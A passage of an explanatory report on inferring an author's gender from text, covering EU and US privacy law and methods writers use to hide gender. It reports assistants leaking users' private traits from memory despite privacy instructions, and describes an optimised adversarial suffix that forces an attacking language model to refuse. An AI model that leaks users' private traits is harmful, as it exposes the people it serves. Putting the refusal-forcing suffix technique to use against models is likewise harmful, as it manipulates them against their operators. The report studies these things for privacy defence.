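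Eighteen people, mostly young and familiar with AI, can't represent chatbot users in general. Monteiro and colleagues also showed them what a model could infer, which may differ from what ChatGPT had inferred. Because each question paired a recipient with a use, the ratings can't show whether people objected to advertisers as recipients or to advertising as a use.

### Assistants that reveal their users' traits

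An AI assistant can reveal a trait that its user has avoided mentioning. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *InferPriv* with 10 invented users, 10 private traits and 10 routine tasks, such as booking a hotel. They put records suggesting one trait into the assistant's memory and asked it to answer a message from a colleague or travel coordinator. For a user with diabetes, a reply might request a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast without naming the illness.

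Another language model then read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the sender. The researchers counted a case as a leak if any of five replies led to a correct guess. They subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the trait when the assistant had no records of it, and excluded tasks that required the assistant to mention the trait.

| Assistant | Named the trait | Trait guessed | Named it, with privacy instruction | Trait guessed, with privacy instruction |
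|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

When told not to overshare, three of the assistants almost entirely stopped naming the trait, but their replies still revealed it in 16% to 25% of cases. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer didn't help much. Huang and colleagues suggest that an assistant could ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medicine, and get the user's approval before sending anything revealing.

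The traits concerned health, religion and money. They included pregnancy, with clues such as requests for pasteurised food and extra legroom, but not gender. The figures describe a worst case over five replies, and a busy hotel clerk may not infer what a model infers when someone asks it to guess.

### A gender label under the GDPR

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to "personal data", meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam answers. A classifier's guess about a customer's gender is also an assessment of a person, so it is personal data if the company can link it to someone. The GDPR has no general exemption for text that people have made public, but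 it does exempt purely personal activities, such as a reader wondering about a reviewer's gender.

Article 4 of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone. Its examples include health, interests and behaviour. Gender isn't one of them, but the list is open-ended. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a business isn't profiling customers if it sorts them by known age or gender only to produce statistics, without drawing conclusions about individuals. Predicting each customer's gender to choose which advertisements to show them very probably counts as profiling.

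Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. A company would most likely rely on consent, the need to perform a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that the customer's rights don't outweigh.

The Court applied the last two to gender in case C-394/23, decided in January 2025. The French railway's ticketing company, SNCF Connect, made online customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an anti-discrimination association, objected. The company said it needed the titles to address customers politely, but the Court found that a personalised greeting isn't indispensable to selling a train ticket, since the company could use a neutral one. The company also mentioned night trains with carriages reserved for one gender, which might justify asking passengers on those trains, but not everyone.

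The Court was also sceptical about legitimate interest. The company could not rely on an interest it had not told customers about when it collected the data, or collect more than was strictly necessary. The customers' rights could override that interest, particularly if there was a risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

The Court's reasons in this ruling also apply to a company that infers gender instead of asking for it, because they concern whether the company needs the information and has told people why it wants it. A silent inference does worse on the second point than a compulsory question, because the customer can at least see the question.

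**Accuracy.** Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose it is used for, and Article 16 lets people have mistakes corrected. In Case C-247/23, decided in March 2025, Hungary had recorded an Iranian refugee, a trans man, as female in its asylum register. The authority refused to change the entry because he had not proved he had had surgery. The Court held that it could ask for reasonable evidence but could not demand surgery. The Court also indicated that if the purpose of the entry is to identify the person, it should reflect the gender he lives in, not the one assigned at birth.

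The ruling is about a public register, but the accuracy rule applies to companies too. If a company labels a male customer "Female, 0.82", it might argue that the record is accurate because it stores only the probability the classifier returned. This defence is plausible while the company treats the figure as an estimate, but much weaker once it addresses him as a woman, because it is then using the figure as a fact about him.

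Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. If the company profiles them for another purpose and relies on legitimate interest, it can continue after an objection only if it shows compelling grounds.

Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Most targeted advertisements probably don't have such effects, according to the 2018 guidelines, but prices high enough to shut someone out of a service might. Rejecting a job application would be a clearer case. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same rule could apply to a firm that sells gender labels if its clients relied on them as heavily for important decisions.

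### Sensitive facts that a label can reveal

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health, sex life and sexual orientation, but not gender. A company normally can't use these data without explicit consent or another specific exception, and legitimate interest isn't enough.

Gender can still help to reveal data in a special category, such as sexual orientation. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials and the heads of some publicly funded bodies to declare their interests. The declarations included the names of spouses and partners, and an ethics commission published much of this information online. No one had to state their sexual orientation, but readers could usually deduce it from the two names. The Court held that publishing data that could indirectly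 reveal sexual orientation counts as processing special category data.

Author gender inference makes the same deduction possible. If a customer writes "my husband" and a classifier labels the customer "male", the two together suggest that the customer is a gay man. The customer may well be a woman whom the classifier mislabelled. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it.

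The law is less clear about trans people. "Transgender" isn't one of the special categories, and the Court did not add it in the Hungarian case. Information about hormones or surgery is health data, so an inference that someone is having such treatment is covered. An inference that someone is trans, without reference to treatment, might also be covered, but the Court hasn't settled this.

The law makes an exception for facts that people have "manifestly made public", but the exception is narrow. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In 2024 the Court held that this did not allow Meta to gather other data about his orientation from outside its platform and use them for personalised advertising.

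### Whether the AI Act applies to text

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "biometric categorisation", the use of AI to assign people to categories based on their biometric data. It defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Faces and fingerprints are the standard examples.

Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 suggest that writing style is not biometric. For software that detects emotions, they treat the content of a written text as non-biometric and the way someone presses the keys as biometric. By the same reasoning, inferring gender from a review's words falls outside the rules, while inferring it from typing rhythm falls within them. The guidelines aren't binding, so the Court could decide otherwise. One could argue that writing style is a behavioural characteristic, since investigators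 use it to recognise authors.

Even if writing style were biometric, the Act wouldn't ban gender inference. Its ban on biometric categorisation covers inferences about race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. Biometric software that infers gender would instead count as "high-risk", and its developers would have to manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight.

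A text classifier can also be high-risk because of how it is used. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, targeting job advertisements and profiling people in criminal investigations. A program that inferred gender from cover letters to help rank candidates would therefore be high-risk. A program that police used to profile the writer of an anonymous threat probably would be too. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed here. In June 2026, Parliament approved amendments that keep the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

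Older equality law may matter more to ordinary customers. A 2004 EU directive forbids sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, with some exceptions, so it limits what a company can do with a gender label, however the company obtained it. The directive doesn't cover the content of advertising, so a shop can show men and women different advertisements but normally can't charge them different prices for the same product. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with special-category data, which includes an inferred sexual orientation but not an inferred gender.

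### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to change parts of the GDPR. Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules* explains that the Commission's 2025 package has two parts, one amending the AI Act and another, the "Digital Omnibus", amending the GDPR and other laws.

The most relevant proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data that someone could use to identify an individual would not necessarily have counted as personal. A company that bought reviews posted under usernames might then have argued that its gender labels weren't personal data, because only the original website knew who the reviewers were. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change.

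On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. According to White, it keeps the current definition of personal data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position would also make it simpler for organisations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests, and would relax some duties to inform people in low-risk situations. Both changes could affect inferred gender, because customers depend on requests and notices to find out that a company has labelled them. The position also keeps a proposed exception that would let AI developers process some sensitive data, but adds safeguards.

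None of this is law yet, so the GDPR's existing rules on profiling and accuracy still apply. According to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, the member states can't start negotiating with Parliament until Parliament has its own position, and Parliament's talks were paused in early December because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the campaign group EDRi welcomed the removal of several changes proposed in an earlier draft but still called for the proposal to be rejected outright.

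### American state laws

American rules on inferred gender come mostly from the states. The California Consumer Privacy Act covers larger businesses and those that trade heavily in data. It treats inferences as personal information when a business draws them "to create a profile about a consumer" that reflects characteristics, preferences or behaviour.

In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that consumers have the right to see the inferences a business has made about them, such as their gender, when they ask what it knows about them. This includes inferences based on public information, but the business doesn't have to reveal how its algorithm works. The opinion doesn't bind courts, but it counters the argument that an inference from a public review can't have more protection than the review itself.

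Californians can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information and can stop it from selling their data. But they have no general right to stop a business from inferring their gender for its own use. The right to deletion covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer, which seems to exclude inferences the business made itself.

California's list of "sensitive" information includes sexual orientation but not gender or transgender status. Oregon, Delaware, New Jersey and Maryland go further than both California and the GDPR by listing a person's status as transgender or non-binary as sensitive. In the first three, a business generally needs consent to process such data. Maryland allows processing only when strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer has requested, and forbids selling the data.

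These laws protect data that "reveal" the status, and it is unclear whether a wrong guess reveals anything. Oregon's definition of personal data includes "derived data", which makes it easier to argue that the law covers an inference. An ordinary label of "male" or "female" isn't sensitive in any of the four states unless it also shows that someone is trans or non-binary.

### A shop that infers gender from reviews

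Suppose an online clothing shop has 50,000 customers who have written reviews. Each review appears under a username, but the shop can link it to an account. The shop runs a classifier on the reviews and adds "male" or "female" to every account to choose which offers to email. If the classifier labels 80% of the customers correctly, 10,000 accounts get the wrong label.

In the EU, inferring customers' gender from their reviews is profiling, and the shop must tell customers about it. The shop would probably struggle to show that it needs the label, because the purchase history already shows who buys dresses or ties and is better evidence of what someone wants to buy next. The label can also be wrong for reasons that participants in the ChatGPT study would recognise, since couples share accounts and people review presents they bought for others.

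Consent would give the shop a firmer legal basis. But if the shop has to ask customers for permission to guess their gender, it could instead ask them their gender, as an optional question, and get more accurate answers.

The label can also suggest a customer's sexual orientation when combined with his reviews, for example if the shop labels him "male" and a review mentions his husband. In the EU, the shop would probably need his explicit consent to keep using the label and the review together. It could not rely on his having published the review, because he mentioned a husband in it but not his own gender.

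The shop's duties depend on what it does with the labels. The American column is for a shop large enough for the state laws to apply.

| What the shop does | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the share of women among reviewers and keeps no labels | The GDPR applies, but this probably isn't profiling | California's right to see inferences probably doesn't apply, because the shop builds no profiles |
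| Stores labels and chooses its own email offers by them | The shop needs a legal basis, and must stop if the customer objects | Californians can see the label and ask for a correction |
| Sells the labels to an advertising company | The shop almost certainly needs consent | Californians can opt out of the sale |
| Gives women a discount on the same boots | The 2004 equality directive normally forbids it | California's civil rights law normally forbids it |
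| Flags accounts whose label contradicts the title the customer chose | Necessity and accuracy are hard to show, and Article 9 may apply | Oregon requires consent if the flag reveals that someone is trans or non-binary |

California's supreme court ruled against a similar discount in 1985, when a man challenged car washes that charged women less on "Ladies' Day". The car washes advertised their offer, but if a shop sent its discount only to customers whom a classifier had labelled "female", a man would have no reason to suspect that he was paying more, and neither would a woman labelled "male".

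## How writers can hide the signal, and how well it works

A writer who doesn't want software to guess their gender can change a text before posting it. Researchers call this obfuscation, and they call whoever runs the classifier the attacker. The writer wants the attacker to do no better than chance, which is 50% accuracy if men and women are equally common. Pushing accuracy far below 50% can backfire. If a method makes a classifier wrong about 80% of the people who use it, an attacker who knows they use it can reverse the predictions and be right about 80% of them.

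### Removing explicit clues

The simplest method is to remove words that state or imply a gender, for example by changing "my husband" to "my partner". Commercial anonymisers automate part of this by finding names, places, jobs and dates and covering them with asterisks. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested Microsoft's tool on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier research. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the writers' traits, which included sex, age and location, from the original comments, and 66.3% after the tool had covered everything it recognised.

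The tool misses clues that aren't on its list. In a made-up comment by a school principal in Cape Town, it hid "principal" and "students" but left "yebo", a Zulu word for "yes", and GPT-4 guessed South Africa. Clues to gender can also survive this kind of editing, as they did in biographies without names or pronouns. The edited texts are also hard to read. In a trial with 50 people, participants considered only 37% of the tool's versions usable in an online conversation.

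### Swapping words

A program can also replace words that are merely more common among one gender. Reddy and Knight (2016), in *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, built one that lets users choose which gender they want a classifier to predict. It goes through a text word by word:

1. It measures how strongly the word is associated with the chosen gender.
2. If the word points to the other gender, it looks for words with a similar meaning and grammatical role that fit the chosen gender better.
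3. It picks the candidate that best suits the two words on either side.

The association between a word *f* and a gender *y* is

nPMI(*f*, *y*) = log[P(*f*, *y*) / (P(*f*)P(*y*))] / −log P(*f*, *y*)

where P(*f*, *y*) is the probability that a randomly chosen word is *f* and comes from a writer of gender *y*. The program subtracts the figure for the other gender from the figure for the chosen one. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is "excited", that women write 70% of its uses, and that each gender writes half of all words. The association is then 0.035 for women and −0.049 for men. For a woman who wants to pass as a man, the difference is −0.084, so the program looks for a replacement.

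Reddy and Knight tested this on Twitter and Yelp users whose gender they had inferred from first names. A similarity threshold sets how close in meaning a replacement must be to the original. The table shows how often the attacker's classifier still predicted a user's recorded gender when every user tried to pass as the other gender.

| Similarity required | Twitter: words changed | Twitter: attacker's accuracy | Yelp: words changed | Yelp: attacker's accuracy |
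|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0% | 69.7% | 0% | 74.7% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 62.1% | 0.6% | 38.8% |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 48.4% | 4.6% | 34.7% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 22.2% | 12.7% | 8.1% |

On Twitter, a threshold of 0.8 reduced the attacker's accuracy to nearly chance. On Yelp, the loosest setting reduced accuracy the most, but an attacker who knew about it could reverse the predictions and correctly identify the gender of 92% of users, far more than from the original reviews.

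The researchers collected no independent ratings of the rewritten texts. In their examples, some changes are harmless, such as "Took my friend here" becoming "Took my buddy here", but others alter the facts. The program turned "burgers" into "paninis" and "My wife and I" into "My husband and I".

### When the writer doesn't know the classifier

Reddy and Knight gave the attacker and the word-swapping program text from different users of the same website, and the attacker's classifier only counted single words. A real writer rarely knows this much about the attacker. In *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild*, Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała (2021) measured how well hiding works when the writer has to test changes against a substitute classifier.

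Their program trains its own simple classifier, then deletes each word in turn to find the words whose removal most reduces the score for the writer's gender. It masks those words and uses BERT to suggest replacements from the context. It then ranks the suggestions by how well they preserve the meaning of the text.

The researchers edited 200 batches of up to 100 tweets, 55% of them by men. One attacker used logistic regression, like the stand-in, and the other used an SVM on words and character sequences. For the last column, the program accepted only replacements that passed checks on grammar and meaning, and stopped editing once the stand-in's prediction changed.

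| Stand-in's training data | Attacker's classifier | Accuracy on original tweets | After editing | After editing with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as attacker's | Same type | 88.5% | 0% | 38.0% |
| Same as attacker's | Different type | 94.0% | 8.5% | 72.5% |
| Other tweets | Same type | 88.5% | 12.0% | 76.0% |
| Other tweets | Different type | 94.0% | 42.0% | 89.0% |
| Tweets from hate-speech research | Different type | 94.0% | 79.0% | 88.0% |

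The defence weakened as the stand-in became less similar to the attacker's classifier. Two classifiers can give a text the same score for different reasons. Suppose both give a tweet a score of 1, which means a 73% probability of "female". The stand-in relies heavily on "sooo", so replacing that word lowers its score by 1.5, to −0.5, or 38%. The attacker's classifier relies more on other clues, so the same edit lowers its score by only 0.2, to 0.8, or 69%. It still predicts "female", even though the stand-in no longer does.

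The hate-speech tweets probably worked badly because they were unrepresentative of ordinary Twitter users. A stand-in model trained on them correctly identified the gender of only 62% of the attacker's test users, compared with 89% for one trained on the second set of tweets. The researchers collected that second set in less than a day by searching for users who stated their gender, so a determined writer could do the same.

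The checks preserved more of the original wording but removed most of the protection. Without them, the edits could be fluent but wrong. In one tweet, "i need another job asap" became "i need another guy man", and none of its three raters noticed that a program had changed it. Raters spotted about 62% of these texts as altered when the stand-in had learned from the better tweets, compared with 95% when a version chose synonyms without looking at the context.

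*Effective writing style imitation via combinatorial paraphrasing* (2019) describes how an attacker can adapt by retraining the classifier on disguised texts, so that it can infer the writer's gender despite the disguise. The writer would then need a new stand-in for the attacker's classifier, but can't withdraw texts the attacker has already copied.

### Neural style transfer

Style transfer systems learn from many sentences to rewrite text in another style while keeping its content. In *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling* (2022), Tokpo and Calders tried to make women's Yelp reviews look as if men had written them.

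In one example, the original sentence is "i had prosecco and my boyfriend ordered a beer". The system uses a classifier to find the words that most suggest a female author, and blanks out "boyfriend". BERT then produces a vector for the gap from the surrounding words. A separate network, trained to keep the content but remove signs of the author's gender, summarises the original sentence as another vector. The system averages the two vectors and chooses a word that fits the result, in this case "wife".

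The table compares Tokpo and Calders' system with a version that lacked the content summary, and with the back-translation system, which rebuilds a sentence from a translation of it. Perplexity measures how hard it is for a language model to predict the words, so lower perplexity suggests more fluent text.

| Version of the women's sentences | Classified as by a man | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
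|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.8% | 100% | 11.4 |
| Tokpo and Calders' system | 43.2% | 99.1% | 45.2 |
| Back-translation | 68.8% | 95.5% | 63.3 |
| Without the content summary | 84.2% | 96.6% | 45.7 |

The last system fooled the classifier most often, but mostly by replacing feminine words with "pistol". Its similarity score was still higher than back-translation's, and its perplexity was almost the same as the full system's. These automatic scores are therefore poor evidence that a rewritten text still makes sense. They also don't measure whether the text is true. For example, a woman who posts that her wife ordered a beer has hidden her gender from the classifier by saying something false about her life.

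### An LLM that checks its own guesses

Staab and colleagues' own method uses one language model to play the attacker and another to rewrite the text. If *t*ᵢ is the text after *i* rounds and *A*ᵢ is the attacker's set of guesses about it, with reasons, the next version is

*t*ᵢ₊₁ = M(*t*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ)

where M is the rewriting model. The process stops when the attacker can't infer any of the traits or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

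The attacker would probably guess "female" from the prosecco sentence and cite "boyfriend". The rewriter might then change "my boyfriend" to "my partner". If the attacker still guessed "female" because of the prosecco, the rewriter might next produce "we both ordered drinks". That sentence is vaguer than the style transfer system's, but it is true.

With GPT-4 as both attacker and rewriter, the accuracy of the final test fell from 86.7% to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the texts without seeing the attacker's guesses, accuracy after five rounds was about ten points higher. In the trial with 50 people, the rewritten texts scored 0.89 out of 1 for readability and 0.73 for preserving meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Microsoft's tool. The score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

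The 41.6% is an average over eight traits, so it is of little use for judging the result on gender. Random guessing would get half of the sex labels right but almost none of the cities. Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 made some of its correct guesses without real evidence. For one rewritten comment about a bad haircut, GPT-4 wrote that nothing indicated the author's gender, then correctly guessed "male". The test counts this as a failure of the disguise. In other cases the subject was a clue, as when a comment no longer mentioned its author's sex but was still about shades of lipstick.

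One round with GPT-4 cost less than 3.5 cents per comment, and five rounds with a small open-weight model cost about a fifth of a cent. Writers can also run an open-weight model on their own computer, which avoids sending the original text to an AI company.

### Making the attacker's model refuse

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extended this method in two ways. First, the rewriter also receives a list of the words a language model paid most attention to when inferring the trait, and a step-by-step account of the inference. Second, after the rewrite, a short string designed to make the attacker's model refuse to answer is added to the end of the post.

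To find that string, a program starts with a handwritten phrase and replaces parts of it at random. It keeps changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply with "I", until the probability reaches 80%. It then searches for changes that make the next word "cannot" or "apologize". The search requires the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, so the researchers used open-weight models.

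They report separate results for gender with Llama 2 13B as the attacker.

| Defence | Gender inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 79.25% |
| Rewriting | 52.83% |
| Added string | 0% |

The figures imply that 53 of the artificial texts had gender labels, and that rewriting cut the number of correct answers from 42 to 28. A coin toss would get 26 or 27 right. The 0% for the added string comes from counting every refusal as a wrong answer. An attacker who tossed a coin after each refusal would be right half the time, so for gender the string gives hardly any more protection than rewriting. The string does make profiling less convenient, because the attacker's program receives no usable label.

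Attackers can also remove the string. The researchers tried deleting the last few characters of each post, or having GPT-4o clean up anything that looked odd. Without the defence, Llama 3.1 8B inferred the eight traits with 57.1% accuracy overall. Adding the string reduced this to zero, but accuracy rose to 33.9% after GPT-4o cleaned the posts. The string would also do nothing against an SVM or a human reader, since it works by making a chatbot refuse to answer.

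Rewriting can also remove details that matter to the writer, a loss the gender figures don't measure. In one example, a man recalls his teenage love of James Bond and imagines himself, "a bloke in Montreal", in Sean Connery's place. The rewritten post leaves out Bond and describes "a person in a city" who enjoys "famous movies". This hid the man's gender, but the model then misgendered him. It changed its prediction from male to female partly because the text now seemed "relatable and expressive", a stereotype of women's writing.

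### What ordinary users can do

Wang and Feamster also showed each of their 240 participants four short artificial comments and asked which of eight traits a language model could infer. When the trait was sex, between 42% and 50% of participants recognised it, compared with the 40% expected from random answers. The researchers then revealed the trait and asked participants to rewrite the comment to block the inference.

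Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% when given the same information and a simple prompt. Rescriber is a tool that removes personal details from messages to chatbots. Among the comments in which it found such details, it succeeded with 24% when it replaced them with placeholders and 12% when it replaced them with more general words.

To see what people had tried, the researchers examined 124 of the rewrites. Some used more than one strategy.

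| Strategy | Share of rewrites using it | Worked |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting a clue | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Making the text ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant information | 10% | 58% |

The success rates are higher than 28% because the researchers deliberately picked similar numbers of successful and failed rewrites. The comparison between strategies is more useful, although only 14 rewrites used ambiguity. Rewording was the most popular strategy and the least successful, probably because it often leaves the clue in place. One comment implied its author was a man by remarking that drama clubs usually have more women. A participant scrambled the sentence until it was barely readable but kept the reference to women in drama clubs, and the model still inferred "male".

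These participants knew which trait to hide, whereas people posting comments usually don't know. But the participants hadn't written the comments, and people may take more care with their own.

### Removing gender from a model's vectors

A company may want to keep its own model from using an author's gender, for instance when the model ranks job applications. One method trains two networks against each other. The first turns each text into a vector for the main task, and the second learns to predict the author's gender from that vector. Training rewards the first network when the second predicts incorrectly.

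Elazar and Goldberg tested this on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). By the end of training, the second network predicted the trait no better than chance, which suggested that the vectors no longer contained it. But a new classifier trained on the finished vectors predicted the trait well above chance. The first network had learned to hide the trait only from the network it was trained against, much as a writer may learn to evade only one stand-in classifier.

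A later method, which Ravfogel and colleagues described in *Null It Out* (2020), removes the direction that a linear probe uses. If the probe has weights *w*, it replaces each vector *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − ((*w*·*h*) / |*w*|²)*w*

Now *w*·*h*′ = 0 for every text, so the probe gives the same answer for everyone. The method then trains another probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats until new probes fail to predict gender. Steering a chatbot's estimate of its user, by contrast, moves vectors along such a direction instead of deleting it. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that removes, in a single step, everything a linear classifier could use.

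These guarantees don't cover other kinds of classifier. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 or −1 for women and 3 or −3 for men, with each value equally common within its group. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression learns nothing from the number and gives everyone a 50% probability of being a woman. A classifier that ignores the minus sign identifies every author's gender. Removing every pattern that reveals gender would also remove useful information, such as an applicant's years as a midwife.

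### AI-assisted writing

Many people now have a chatbot polish their emails and posts, which may unintentionally disguise their style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* compared texts before and after language models rewrote them, and found that the models kept the main content but made the styles more alike. Polishing is likely to remove drawn-out spellings, repeated exclamation marks and other habits that classifiers have used to predict gender.

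Text rewritten by an assistant usually keeps its subject, however. If an assistant had removed all the style from the blogs that Argamon and colleagues studied but kept the content words, their classifier's accuracy might have fallen by only one percentage point. Staab and colleagues got a similar result when they ran the Reddit comments through Dipper, a model that paraphrases text without trying to hide anything. Dipper improved privacy only slightly and damaged the text considerably.

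Polishing a text with a chatbot should do the most to hide the author's gender when style is the main evidence, as in two reviews of the same restaurant. Even then, a classifier trained on older, unassisted writing may fail only because polished text differs from its training data, and it may recover after training on polished text. A chatbot asked specifically to hide the author's gender can go further and remove mentions of a husband or a beard as well as exclamation marks.

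### Who has to do the hiding

All the methods for writers leave the work to the person at risk of being profiled. Yan and colleagues accept this as a practical necessity, since AI companies can't easily stop their models from making inferences without making them less useful. Wang and Feamster conclude from their participants' mistakes that privacy can't depend on users' vigilance. Customers have no reason to disguise their reviews unless they know that a shop labels reviewers by gender, and even then they must choose between being profiled and omitting details such as a mention of a husband.

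The methods may also push people towards one way of writing. Reddy and Knight note that some women already try to pass as men in online forums to avoid harassment, and Tokpo and Calders' experiment converted sentences only from women's style to men's. If women do most of the hiding, the supposedly neutral style may resemble the average man's. Anonymisers that replace details with general terms avoid this, but the loss of detail also makes posts more alike, as happened with the James Bond fan's post.

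A recognisable neutral style can itself reveal gender. Suppose a forum has equal numbers of men and women who post equally often, and 60% of the women but 20% of the men use an anonymiser. The probability that a woman wrote an anonymised post is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, even if the post contains no other clue to gender. The disguise would hide gender only if men and women used it equally often, which would require men who don't need it to use it too.
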